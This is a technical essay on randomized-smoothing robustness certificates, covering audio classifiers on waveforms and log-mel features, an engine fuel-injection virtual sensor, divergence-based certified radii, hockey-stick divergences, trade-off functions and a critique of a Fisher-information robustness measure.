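A camera's pixels all share one scale, so a Euclidean radius means the same thing in every coordinate. With other sensors, the same radius can stand for very different amounts of noise, because software rescales and converts a sound recording before a network classifies it, and an engine controller combines readings from different instruments.

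Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, study this problem for sound by applying randomized smoothing to two collections of recordings. Speech Commands contains one-second clips of spoken words, which their classifier sorts into 12 classes. ESC-50 contains five-second clips of 50 kinds of environmental sound, such as animal noises. Each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of a clip, at a confidence level of 99.9%.

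### From a waveform to log-mel features

A digital recording is a waveform, here a list of 16,000 air-pressure readings per second. Many audio classifiers first convert it to log-mel features, which describe how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, set out the steps, which look like this with Park and colleagues' settings:

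1. Cut the waveform into overlapping frames of 400 samples, with a new frame every 160 samples, and fade out the edges of each frame.
2. Split each frame into frequencies with a Fourier transform and square the results to get the power at each frequency.
3. Add up the power in 64 overlapping bands, spaced to match human hearing.
4. Take the logarithm of each sum.

A one-second clip becomes about 6,400 features. Let $\psi$ stand for this conversion, $f$ for the classifier as a whole, $h$ for the part that reads the features, and $T$ for any adjustment that the program makes after adding noise. Smoothing noise can then enter in three ways:

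$$f(x+\eta), \qquad h(\psi(x)+\eta), \qquad f(T(x+\eta)).$$

The smoothing theorem holds for all three, but the certified ball lies in the space where the program adds the noise. The first and third certificates therefore cover changes to the waveform, and the second covers changes to the features.

A ball of features does not correspond to any ball of waveforms. Reversing the sign of every sample moves the waveform by twice its own norm but leaves the power in each band, and therefore the features, unchanged. Conversely, in a nearly silent passage, a faint hiss that hardly changes the waveform can raise the power in a band a hundredfold, which adds 4.6 to its natural logarithm.

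Comparing certified accuracies across the two spaces is therefore misleading. At $\sigma = 0.02$, 68.42% of the ESC-50 clips received a correct label and a radius above zero when the features were smoothed, compared with 65.53% when the waveform was smoothed. On Speech Commands, the waveform result was higher, at 92.10% compared with 91.59% for features. The same $\sigma$ also represents different noise in each space, since 0.02 is 2% of the typical signal level in the waveform but a 2% change in the power of one band in a natural logarithm. The ESC-50 waveform result also has a spread of almost 3 percentage points, as large as the features' apparent advantage.

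### Why two datasets have the same radius

Park and colleagues' waveform certificates have the same median radius on both datasets at every noise level. Accuracy here means the share of clips with a correct label and a radius above zero.

| $\sigma$ | Median radius | Speech Commands: accuracy | Signal-to-noise ratio | ESC-50: accuracy | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.007996 | 92.25% | 83.98 dB | 68.70% | 90.97 dB |
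| 0.005 | 0.015993 | 92.55% | 77.96 dB | 68.53% | 84.95 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.031986 | 92.65% | 71.94 dB | 68.17% | 78.93 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.063972 | 92.10% | 65.92 dB | 65.53% | 72.91 dB |

The radii agree because they are all $3.1986\,\sigma$, the largest radius that 10,000 draws can certify, which requires every draw to get the same label. The median clip reached this maximum on both datasets, so the median radius reflects the number of draws much more than the sounds. Accuracy on Speech Commands hardly changes as $\sigma$ grows eightfold, which suggests that the classifier could have stayed accurate under considerably more noise than the experiment used.

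The signal-to-noise ratio compares the radius $R$ with the length of the recording:

$$20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{R}.$$

A lower ratio means a stronger certificate, because it allows a louder disturbance. Park and colleagues attribute the 6.99 dB gap between the datasets to different waveform energies. The energies differ because the environmental sound clips last five seconds and the other clips last one. The software scales every recording to a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 1, so the environmental sounds are no louder after scaling. But a scaled clip with $d$ samples has a Euclidean norm of $\sqrt d$, which is 126.5 for one second and 282.8 for five. These norms differ by a factor of $\sqrt5$, or 6.99 dB.

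Both certificates cover very little noise. In a 16-bit recording whose RMS level is a tenth of full scale, the rounding error is about 81 dB below the signal. At $\sigma = 0.0025$, the certified radius for Speech Commands is smaller than the norm of that error. Background hiss 30 dB below the signal has a norm 63 times the largest median radius in the table.

As with cameras, noise outside the ball can still be harmless. But $\sigma$ was 25 times $\tau$ for the camera, while here the hiss has $\tau = 0.032$, which is more than the largest $\sigma$. If the hiss is white and the median vote share under it is 99.93%, the isoperimetric inequality shows only that the failure probability is at most 2.2%.

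Decibel figures from different papers are not directly comparable either. Ryou and colleagues bound the effect of a waveform disturbance on the log-mel features by enclosing the conversion's squares and logarithms between straight lines, much as CROWN does with ReLUs. Their decibels compare the largest sample of the disturbance with the largest sample of the signal. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used tighter bounds for the network that follows the conversion, and certified 46% of the tested Speech Commands clips at −100 dB, 14% at −90 dB and 3% at −80 dB. Park and colleagues' measure compares RMS levels instead. If a word's peak is eight times its RMS level, a disturbance that uses the full −100 dB in every sample is only 82 dB below the signal by that measure.

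### Volume and microphones

Scaling also changes how much microphone noise a certified radius covers. Software that brings every recording to the same level amplifies quiet recordings more, including the microphone's own noise. A radius of 0.008 after scaling to an RMS level of 1 corresponds to 0.0008 in the recorder's units if the original level was 0.1, and to 0.00008 if it was 0.01. The same certified radius therefore covers much less electronic noise for a whisper than for a shout.

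Image classifiers have a milder version of this problem because many of them standardize pixel values first. Cohen and colleagues added noise before that step, so their radii are in the original pixel units. If they had first divided the pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, every radius would have been four times as large, but the protection would have been the same.

A change in volume is a very large change in Euclidean distance. If the software keeps its gain fixed, making a one-second clip 0.05% louder reaches the radius of 0.064. If the software rescales each recording to a fixed level, it removes the change before the classifier receives the recording, so the tolerance to volume comes entirely from the preprocessing.

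A certificate can also cover changes in volume directly. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) smooths over random volume changes, which add up in decibels when applied in succession. It reports a certified accuracy of 92% at a radius of 1 dB and 69% at 4 dB. A rise of 4 dB moves one of Park and colleagues' one-second clips by a distance of 74, more than a thousand times their largest median radius. Storing the louder recording in 16 bits rounds it again, so a strict proof must also bound the rounding error.

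Replacing the microphone changes some frequencies more than others. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, model this as a filter that multiplies each frequency band by a constant factor. They searched for harmful filters and found that two widely used types of classifier lost much of their accuracy, even though the training data included random changes in volume. They leave guarantees against such filters to future work.

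Smoothing the features would require much stronger noise, although they are a natural place to start because multiplying a band's power by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm. A microphone that is 1 dB more sensitive in one band shifts about 100 features by 0.23 each, which amounts to a Euclidean distance of 2.3. Certifying that distance with 10,000 draws requires a $\sigma$ of at least 0.72.

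### Clipping cuts the signal

Audio programs often clip samples to the range from −1 to 1 or rescale a recording after adding noise. Park and colleagues divided the distance between the clean recording and the one that reaches the classifier by the norm of the added noise. At $\sigma = 0.0025$, this ratio was 1.000 without any adjustment and practically the same after restoring the RMS level. Clipping raised it to 272 on Speech Commands and 231 on ESC-50, and rescaling the peak raised it to 351 on both datasets.

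These ratios come from clipping the signal itself. The noise is too weak to explain them, since its RMS level is only 1/400 of the signal's. A waveform with an RMS level of 1 must have samples beyond ±1, unless every sample is exactly −1 or 1. Suppose a word fills a tenth of a one-second clip, with silence around it and samples of constant magnitude. Those samples must have magnitude $\sqrt{10} = 3.16$ to give the whole clip an RMS level of 1. Clipping reduces them to 1, which removes 68% of the signal's Euclidean norm. That is 273 times the norm of the noise, close to the measured 272. Setting every sample to zero would give a ratio of 400.

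The ratio of 351 for peak rescaling has a different cause. The paper's formula restores the peak that the recording had before the noise, which would change the recording very little and give a ratio of about 1. A ratio of 351 fits a program that sets every peak to 1, if typical peaks are about eight times the RMS level. The classifier would then receive a waveform of almost the same shape at an eighth of the volume, which would matter to a network that needs input at a fixed level.

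With clipping, accuracy on Speech Commands was 80.05% instead of 92.25%, and on ESC-50 it fell by 15 percentage points to 53.70%. The noise is so weak that clipping the clean recordings would probably have lowered accuracy about as much. Scaling the recordings so that their peaks fit within the range before adding noise would avoid most of this loss.

The certificate remains valid after clipping because clipping counts as part of the base classifier, as did the rounding of noisy images to whole grey levels in Voráček and Hein's work. Park and colleagues state this correctly in their theory, but when discussing their experiments they say that clipping changes the set of certified disturbances. The ball of waveforms stays the same, but the certificate now applies to a classifier that clips and does not transfer to a device that omits this step.

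Park and colleagues want every audio certificate to state which vector it covers, where the noise enters, how the software sets the gain, the raw radius, the radius relative to the signal, and any adjustment made after the noise is added. They also advise choosing the disturbance first, then a representation to suit it. For noise in the sensor or transmission channel, they recommend adding the smoothing noise to the waveform, with the gain computed once from the clean recording and no later adjustment. A device in use has to compute the gain from a noisy recording, so the certificate needs to include the gain rule too.

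### Two sensors in an engine

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) trained a network to estimate how much fuel enters an engine. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. Based on the noise they observed, they allowed an error on this scale of 0.01 in each reading from the first sensor and 0.001 in the reading from the second. The allowed disturbances form a box with a separate limit for each input.

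The output is a quantity, so there is no label to preserve. The certificate instead gives a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for the estimate over the whole box. If the true quantity is $y$, the squared error is at most

$$\max\left((l-y)^2,\,(u-y)^2\right).$$

Robust training minimizes this worst-case error instead of the ordinary error. The network has only 32 hidden neurons because it must fit in an engine controller. This small size allowed a solver to compute the worst-case error exactly after training. The computation took 15 to 20 minutes for all 1,000 test examples. The table gives the mean relative error.

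| Training | No noise | Random noise | Worst noise found by an attack | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| With random noise | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| Robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |

The 16.51% guarantee is an average of the worst-case errors over the test set, so a single estimate can have a larger error. For the smallest fifth of the output range, where a given error is large relative to the quantity, the guaranteed average is 34.52%.

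Random noise does far less harm than the worst noise in the same box, and the robust network is the least accurate of the three under random noise. If independent errors were the only concern, training with random noise would be the better choice. The guarantee is more useful against correlated errors. For example, a drift that shifts every reading of the first sensor by 0.01 lies inside the box, but independent random draws would almost never produce it.

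Wong and colleagues also lost less accuracy when they concentrated training on larger injections, from 0.6 to 1.0 on the normalized scale, where accuracy matters more. In that range, the resulting network had a relative error of about 3% without noise and a guaranteed limit of 10.69% with noise, compared with 2.7% and 17.78% for standard training.

A Euclidean ball fits this box badly. The largest ball inside the box has a radius of 0.001, limited by the second sensor's noise, so it covers only a tenth of the noise in any reading from the first. With 100 readings from the first sensor, a ball containing the whole box would have a radius of 0.1, and the certificate would have to cover errors in the second sensor a hundred times larger than its actual noise.

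Without scaling, the certified radius depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If a network takes pressure in bar and temperature in degrees, a radius of 1 covers an error of 1 bar or 1 degree. If an engineer switches to kilopascals and adjusts the weights so that every output stays the same, a radius of 1 covers only 0.01 bar. Smoothing noise with $\sigma = 1$ shrinks in the same way, so the vote shares change too, even though the base classifier still gives the same output for the same physical measurements. Scaling every input to run from 0 to 1 removes the dependence on units, but it doesn't match the radius to the sensors' errors, because a sensor's range doesn't determine its accuracy.

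*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives each input its own limit because a robot's positions, velocities and torques have no common unit. Another option is to divide each channel by its noise level before measuring distance, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid in the original units.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) points out that certifying each sensor separately, with the others assumed exact, misses the worst combination of disturbances. Two errors may each use up half of a safety margin and together use up all of it. Wong and colleagues' box avoids this problem because it covers simultaneous errors in both sensors.

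## One vote share, six distance measures

The certified radii given so far for smoothed classifiers use the half-space argument of Cohen and colleagues. A divergence can also convert vote shares into a radius, and different divergences give different radii. At a vote share of 90%, five common divergences give radii between $0.94\sigma$ and $1.05\sigma$, while the half-space argument gives $1.28\sigma$. All six are radii of Euclidean balls, so switching to another divergence will not by itself fit a certificate to a sensor.

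### The recipe

Li, Wang and colleagues developed the method for Rényi divergence in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), and Hayes extended it to five other measures in *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (2020). Let $P = (p_1, p_2, \dots)$ be the vote shares at a reading $x$, and let $Q$ be the unknown vote shares at another reading $x'$, a distance $r$ from $x$.

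1. Find the smallest value of $D(Q,P)$ among all $Q$ in which the top label of $P$ has lost its lead. Call this value $h$.
2. Compute the divergence between the two clouds of noisy copies, $\mathcal N(x',\sigma^2 I)$ and $\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)$. For each measure here it is an increasing function $g$ of $r/\sigma$.
3. Apply the data-processing inequality. The base classifier turns the clouds into votes, so $D(Q,P) \le g(r/\sigma)$. If $g(r/\sigma) < h$, the votes cannot have moved far enough to change the label.

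The certified radius solves $g(r/\sigma) = h$.

A small divergence between the clouds protects the label, but the label may also hold when the divergence is large, because the clouds can differ in ways that the network ignores. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) blurs the distinction between a small divergence and a stable label by defining robustness itself as a limit on a quantity derived from Rényi divergence. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) object that an impossibility result under an earlier version of this definition implies nothing about certified labels. They are right, although a positive result under the definition, combined with the vote shares, does protect the label.

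### Six radii from the same votes

Take two labels with $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, and set $\sigma = 1$. The nearest vote in which the top label has lost its lead is a tie, $Q = (0.5,\ 0.5)$. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this gives

$$h = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.511, \qquad g(r) = \frac{r^2}{2},$$

so the radius is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.511} = 1.01$. The other divergences need only different formulas:

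| Measure | Smallest divergence to a tie, $h$ | Value of $h$ | Divergence of the clouds, $g(r)$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | $1-\frac{\sqrt{p_1}+\sqrt{p_2}}{\sqrt 2}$ | 0.106 | $1-e^{-r^2/8}$ | 0.94 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $-\ln(2\sqrt{p_1p_2})$ | 0.511 | $r^2/2$ | 1.01 |
| Chi-squared | $\frac{1}{4p_1p_2}-1$ | 1.778 | $e^{r^2}-1$ | 1.01 |
| Rényi, order $\alpha$ (here 1.5) | $\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\frac{p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha}}{2^{\alpha}}$ | 0.799 | $\alpha r^2/2$ | 1.03 |
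| Total variation | $\frac{p_1-p_2}{2}$ | 0.400 | $2\Phi(r/2)-1$ | 1.05 |

With two labels, the Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences give the same radius, $r^2 = \ln\frac{1}{4p_1p_2}$. They correspond to Rényi orders 1 and 2. Every order gives a valid radius, so a designer can use the order that gives the largest one. In this example, that order is just under 1.5.

The half-space argument has no single divergence to put in the table. Its radius is $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. At the other extreme, an older certificate gives a radius of only 0.39 for the same votes, using the formula that Hayes quotes. That certificate is based on differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a noisy output reveals about its input.

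The measures rank differently when the vote is more decisive. The last column uses the highest vote share that can be guaranteed with 99.9% confidence when all 100,000 draws agree.

| Measure | $p_1 = 90\%$ | $p_1 = 99\%$ | $p_1 = 99.993\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.65 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.86 |
| Chi-squared | 1.01 | 1.80 | 2.86 |
| Rényi, best order | 1.03 | 1.91 | 3.23 |
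| Total variation | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
| Half-space argument | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.81 |

Total variation gives the largest radius of the five divergences at 90% and the smallest at 99%. Even a unanimous vote is only 0.5 away from a tie in total variation, and two Gaussian clouds reach that distance at $r = 1.35\sigma$, so no number of votes can raise the radius any higher. Squared Hellinger distance has a similar ceiling at $1.67\sigma$. The other three divergences have no ceiling, because $D(Q,P)$ grows without limit as the rival's share $p_2$ approaches zero.

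The order of the arguments matters too. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Gaussian clouds with the same $\sigma$ is symmetric, but the divergence between the votes is not. The divergence from $P$ to the tie is 0.368 instead of 0.511, which reduces the radius from 1.01 to 0.86. With this version, the radius also cannot exceed $1.18\sigma$.

For Gaussian smoothing noise, there is no practical reason to use any of the five. The half-space formula is simpler and certifies a larger radius from the same vote share. It needs a vote share of 84.1% to certify a radius of $\sigma$, whereas Kullback-Leibler needs 89.8%. Divergences are useful when the exact worst case is too hard to compute, as it can be for other kinds of smoothing noise.

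### Two wrong constants in the published comparison

Hayes's table of radii differs from this calculation in two places. It gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two Gaussians as $r^2/\sigma^2$, twice the correct value, so the radius at 90% comes out as 0.71 instead of 1.01.

The constant would be right for the generalized Gaussian distribution that Hayes uses in the experiments, because its scale parameter $\sigma$ is $\sqrt 2$ times the standard deviation, as a footnote in the appendix explains. But the table compares divergences under ordinary Gaussian noise, and the other rows use the ordinary standard deviation. Kullback-Leibler is therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to the divergence itself.

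The mistake affects the published ranking. Hayes concludes that Kullback-Leibler is always worse than chi-squared, and worse than Hellinger for vote shares between 50% and 99.8%. With the correct constant, Kullback-Leibler beats Hellinger at every share above 50%. It ties with chi-squared when there are two labels and beats it when there are more. For the photograph with 80% of the votes for "bus" and 10% for "tram", Kullback-Leibler gives 0.90, chi-squared gives 0.89, and the half-space argument gives 1.06. Hayes's other rankings still hold, including the advantage of the best Rényi order over chi-squared.

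The error for total variation is more dangerous because it makes the radius too large. The correct formula and the printed one are

$$2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac{p_1-p_2}{4}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac{|p_1-p_2|}{2}\right).$$

At a 90% vote share, the printed formula gives a radius of 2.56, twice the half-space radius of 1.28. A linear classifier's boundary lies at exactly 1.28, so the formula would certify readings well beyond the boundary.

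This looks like a misprint in the table, not an error in the underlying work. In an appendix, Hayes derives the condition that $p_1$ minus the total variation distance must exceed one half, which gives 1.05. The main text also describes the total variation radius as close to the half-space radius for shares just above 50%, and only the correct formula fits that description. The experiments use neither faulty row as printed, since they certify with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and generalized Gaussian noise. But a program that used the printed total variation formula would issue false certificates.

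### The region is always the same ball

None of these corrections changes the shape of the certified region. The two clouds of noisy copies differ only by a shift of $r/\sigma$ standard deviations along the line from $x$ to $x'$. A measure that depends only on the ratio of the two densities therefore depends only on $r/\sigma$.

Every choice of divergence gives a Euclidean ball whose radius is $\sigma$ times a number computed from the votes. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 90% vote share, the six radii range from 0.47 to 0.64. The camera noise considered earlier has length 7.8, which puts it far outside all six balls.

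The region where the label is actually safe can have a very different shape from the certified ball. For a linear classifier, it is everything on one side of the decision boundary, an infinite region, and the ball touches that boundary at a single point. The half-space argument uses a new worst-case base classifier for each direction of disturbance, but a real network cannot be the worst case in every direction at once. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues therefore point out in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* that the certified region can be arbitrarily small compared with the optimal one, even when the radius is nearly optimal.

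Changing the shape means changing the smoothing noise or learning more about the classifier. Li and colleagues replace Gaussian noise with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails, and obtain a radius in the $\ell_1$ norm. Hayes uses generalized Gaussian noise, whose density falls as $\exp(-|z/\sigma|^s)$ in each coordinate, to obtain guarantees in other norms. Choosing $s = 3$ targets the $\ell_3$ norm, but the certificate also has to limit the $\ell_1$ norm:

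$$\frac{\|\delta\|_3^3}{\sigma^3}+\frac{3\,\|\delta\|_1}{\sigma\,\Gamma(1/3)} \le -\ln\!\left(2\sqrt{p_1p_2}+1-p_1-p_2\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial, and $\Gamma(1/3)$ is about 2.68. With $\sigma = 1$ and a 99% vote share, Hayes can certify a length of 0.86 in both norms at once. Camera noise with $\tau = 0.02$ has an $\ell_1$ length of about 2,400 over a 224 by 224 colour frame, so this certificate suits camera noise even less well than the Euclidean ball.

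Yang and colleagues prove a more general limit on certificates for large frames. If a proof uses only the vote shares, no smoothing distribution can support useful certificates in an $\ell_p$ norm beyond a radius of order $\min(1, d^{1/p-1/2})$. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm and this frame, the limit is on the scale of $1/388$, or about two thirds of a grey level, but the theorem leaves a constant factor open.

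### Hockey-stick divergences

The recipe matches the half-space radius only with the right divergence. Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*, found a family of divergences that includes it. Their framework works with arbitrary smoothing distributions, and they tested it on image and audio classification.

An $f$-divergence averages a convex function of the density ratio:

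$$D_f(Q,P) = \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}(z)\right)\right], \qquad f(1)=0.$$

In an $f$-divergence, setting $f(t)$ to $t\ln t$ gives Kullback-Leibler divergence, $(t-1)^2$ gives chi-squared, $1-\sqrt t$ gives squared Hellinger and $|t-1|/2$ gives total variation. Rényi divergence is not an $f$-divergence, but it is an increasing function of one.

Yang and colleagues explain that the first step in the framework is to find a limit $\varepsilon$ on the divergence that covers every shift of the noise inside the norm ball. The second is to find the lowest vote share under any distribution within that limit. Some of these distributions could not be produced by any shift, so the answer is safe but may be pessimistic.

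The search covers distributions over every possible reading, yet convex duality reduces it to two unknown numbers, $\lambda > 0$ and $\kappa$. For a single divergence and two possible outcomes ("top label" and "any other label"), the lowest share is

$$\max_{\lambda,\kappa}\ \kappa-\lambda\varepsilon-\lambda\left[p_1 f^*\!\left(\frac{\kappa-1}{\lambda}\right)+(1-p_1)f^*\!\left(\frac{\kappa}{\lambda}\right)\right],$$

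where $f^*(u) = \sup_{t\ge 0}\,(ut-f(t))$. Any permitted pair $(\lambda,\kappa)$ gives a valid lower bound, so a poor optimizer can weaken the certificate but cannot make it false. For Kullback-Leibler, $f^*(u) = e^{u-1}$. With $p_1 = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.511$, the best $\lambda$ is 0.455 and the lowest share is exactly 50%, in agreement with the radius of 1.01.

The framework also accepts limits on several divergences at once, but with two outcomes this gives no larger radius than the best single limit. For any distribution that produces a tie, averaging the density ratio within each label's region leaves the votes unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, does not increase any $f$-divergence. So if a tie is possible under each limit separately, it is also possible under all of them together. For example, adding a Hellinger limit to a Rényi limit would not increase the radius.

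Hockey-stick divergences do increase it. For a number $\beta \ge 1$, the hockey-stick divergence is

$$H_\beta(Q,P) = \int \max\big(q(z)-\beta\,p(z),\,0\big)\,dz = \max_A\,\big[Q(A)-\beta P(A)\big].$$

Its name comes from the graph of $\max(t-\beta, 0)$, which is flat up to $\beta$ and then rises in a straight line. With $\beta = 1$ it equals total variation. Let $A$ be the set of readings that the base classifier gives the rival label. The definition limits the rival's new share to

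$$Q(A) \le \beta p_2 + H_\beta(Q,P).$$

For two Gaussian clouds, with $m = r/\sigma$,

$$H_\beta = \Phi\!\left(\frac m2-\frac{\ln\beta}{m}\right)-\beta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac m2-\frac{\ln\beta}{m}\right).$$

The radius is the distance at which the upper limit on the rival's share reaches 50%. With $p_2 = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$ gives 1.05, the total variation radius, and $\beta = 4$ gives 1.11. At $\beta = 2.27$ the radius is 1.28, the same as for the half-space argument, and the limit is $H_\beta + \beta p_2 = 0.273 + 0.227 = 0.5$.

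The best $\beta$ is the density ratio at the edge of the worst half-space, so this argument is the Neyman-Pearson proof in different notation. Total variation certifies a smaller radius because it fixes $\beta$ at 1. Yang and colleagues credit Dvijotham and colleagues with the general result that the bound becomes tight when the framework uses all hockey-stick divergences.

Using them all is often impractical. Dvijotham and colleagues found hockey-stick divergences hard to estimate and used them only for Gaussian smoothing, preferring Rényi and Kullback-Leibler divergences for other kinds of smoothing. Someone also has to work out the limits $\varepsilon$ by hand for each combination of noise and norm. According to Yang and colleagues, the framework could provide these limits for a noise density proportional to $\exp(-\|z\|_p)$ only when the disturbance was measured in the same $\ell_p$ norm.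 The framework permits arbitrary noise in principle, but a usable certificate depends on a calculation that may not exist for a given sensor.

### Trade-off functions

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) derives the tight radius through $f$-differential privacy. Here $f$ is a curve, unrelated to the convex function in an $f$-divergence, so we call the curve $T$.

Suppose someone sees one noisy copy and has to guess whether it came from $x$ or $x'$. A guess of $x'$ when the answer is $x$ is a false alarm, and a guess of $x$ when the answer is $x'$ is a miss. The trade-off function $T(a)$ is the lowest possible miss rate for a false-alarm rate of $a$. For Gaussian noise,

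$$T(a) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

The base classifier is such a test if we guess $x$ when it returns "bus" and $x'$ otherwise. Its false-alarm rate is $1-p_1$, and its miss rate is the vote share of "bus" at $x'$. No test has a miss rate below the curve, so this share is at least $T(1-p_1)$, which is the half-space bound again.

The curve also shows how the different divergences relate. For any $\beta$,

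$$H_\beta = \max_a\,\big[1-T(a)-\beta a\big],$$

so each hockey-stick divergence corresponds to a line of slope $-\beta$ that touches the curve from below. Total variation supplies only the line of slope $-1$. At $r = 1.28\sigma$, with $p_1 = 0.9$, that line guarantees "bus" 42% of the votes, while the curve guarantees 50%. The complete curve contains enough information to reconstruct every divergence in the table of radii.

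Lyu and colleagues use this approach mainly because privacy theory has an exact rule for combining several noisy looks at the same input. If look $i$ has noise $\sigma_i$, all the looks together are as revealing as a single look with

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The rule holds even when the result of one look determines what the next one examines. Kullback-Leibler divergences also add up across such looks, but they would give a radius of $1.01\sigma$ instead of $1.28\sigma$ at a 90% vote share.

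Their classifier uses two noisy copies of the image. A network takes the first copy and produces a mask, with a weight between 0 and 1 for each coordinate. The program multiplies the original image by the mask and adds new noise to make the second copy, then classifies a weighted average of the two. Suppose the overall $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the first copy uses noise of 1. The second copy needs noise of 0.58 if the mask keeps every coordinate. If the mask keeps a tenth of the coordinates and blanks out the rest, noise of 0.18 is enough for the same $\ell_\infty$ guarantee.

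Masking helps against disturbances with a limit on each coordinate, because it removes part of the disturbance along with part of the image. It does not help under a Euclidean limit, since the whole disturbance could fall on the coordinates that remain. A per-coordinate limit suits a camera's black-level drift, but the guarantee is small. With an overall $\sigma$ of 0.5 and a 90% vote share, it covers a shift of 0.42 grey levels in every coordinate of a 224 by 224 frame.

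Masking improved ordinary accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on a benchmark that Lyu and colleagues built from CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy by at most 1.6 points. The benefit evidently depends on how much of the image is irrelevant to the label.

### Fisher information measures sensitivity, not a safe distance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, also start from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but apply it to the network's output probabilities without smoothing. A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ that add up to 1. For a small disturbance $\delta$,

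$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big) \approx \frac12\,\delta^{\top}F(x)\,\delta,$$

where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix,

$$F(x) = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_x\ln p(y\mid x)\,\nabla_x\ln p(y\mid x)^{\top}.$$

The largest eigenvalue of $F(x)$ indicates how fast the output changes in the most sensitive direction. Zhang and colleagues average this eigenvalue, or its inverse, over a data set. They present this average as a diagnostic tool to complement attacks.

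A linear classifier with two labels shows why the measure cannot serve as a certificate. If the top label has probability $p$ and the difference between the two scores has gradient $w$, the eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$. At $p = 0.99$, the boundary is $4.6/\|w\|_2$ away. Setting the quadratic approximation equal to the divergence at a tie gives an estimate of $11.3/\|w\|_2$, about two and a half times the true distance.

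Doubling all the scores leaves every label and boundary unchanged, but it raises the probability from 99% to 99.99% and reduces the eigenvalue by a factor of 24. The network looks far more robust because it has become more confident. Smoothing with hard votes avoids this problem because it uses only the labels.

In the experiments, adversarial training cut the average eigenvalue of a ResNet18 by 66% and the success rate of an attack called CW by 68%. The comparison between different networks is less convincing. These are the results for four networks on CIFAR-10, with PGD as a second attack:

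| Network | CW success | PGD success | Average eigenvalue | Average inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 54.55% | 94.81% | 2.18 | 5.16 |
| ViT-B-16 | 39.39% | 96.97% | 0.61 | 77.36 |
| ResNet18 | 22.97% | 89.19% | 0.77 | 124.61 |
| VGG16 | 14.29% | 55.95% | 0.09 | 97,685.6 |

The two versions of the measure rank ViT-B-16 and ResNet18 in opposite order for robustness. The average inverse can also depend heavily on a few images with eigenvalues close to zero. Zhang and colleagues derive a theoretical ranking from the networks' architectures and call it largely consistent with these results. But VGG16 is second from the bottom in that ranking, while it came first on every measure in the experiment.

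An appendix tries to connect the measure to randomized smoothing, and here the proof fails. It begins with the usual radius,

$$r = \frac\sigma2\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of two labels at the same reading. A few lines later, it redefines them as the probabilities of one label at two readings, $p(y\mid x)$ and $p(y\mid x+\delta)$. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation in terms of Kullback-Leibler divergence, limits the difference between these new quantities. The proof then substitutes that limit into the formula for the old ones and concludes that

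$$\mathbb E[r] \le \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma^2}{4}\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(F(x))}.$$

A network that ignores its input is a simple counterexample to the inequality. If it assigns 90% to "bus" for every reading, its output never changes, so $F(x)$ is zero and the inequality limits the radius to zero. But "bus" wins every vote, so the radius is actually unlimited. The inequality permits large radii only for sensitive networks, whereas a good robustness measure should do the opposite.

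Fisher information has a valid connection with smoothing, though Zhang and colleagues do not give it. The connection uses the Fisher information matrix of the smoothed classifier's vote shares instead of the network's own probabilities. A Gaussian cloud has Fisher information $I/\sigma^2$ about the position of its centre, and by the data-processing inequality for Fisher information, classifying samples from the cloud cannot increase it. The largest eigenvalue for the vote shares is therefore at most $1/\sigma^2$ for any network.

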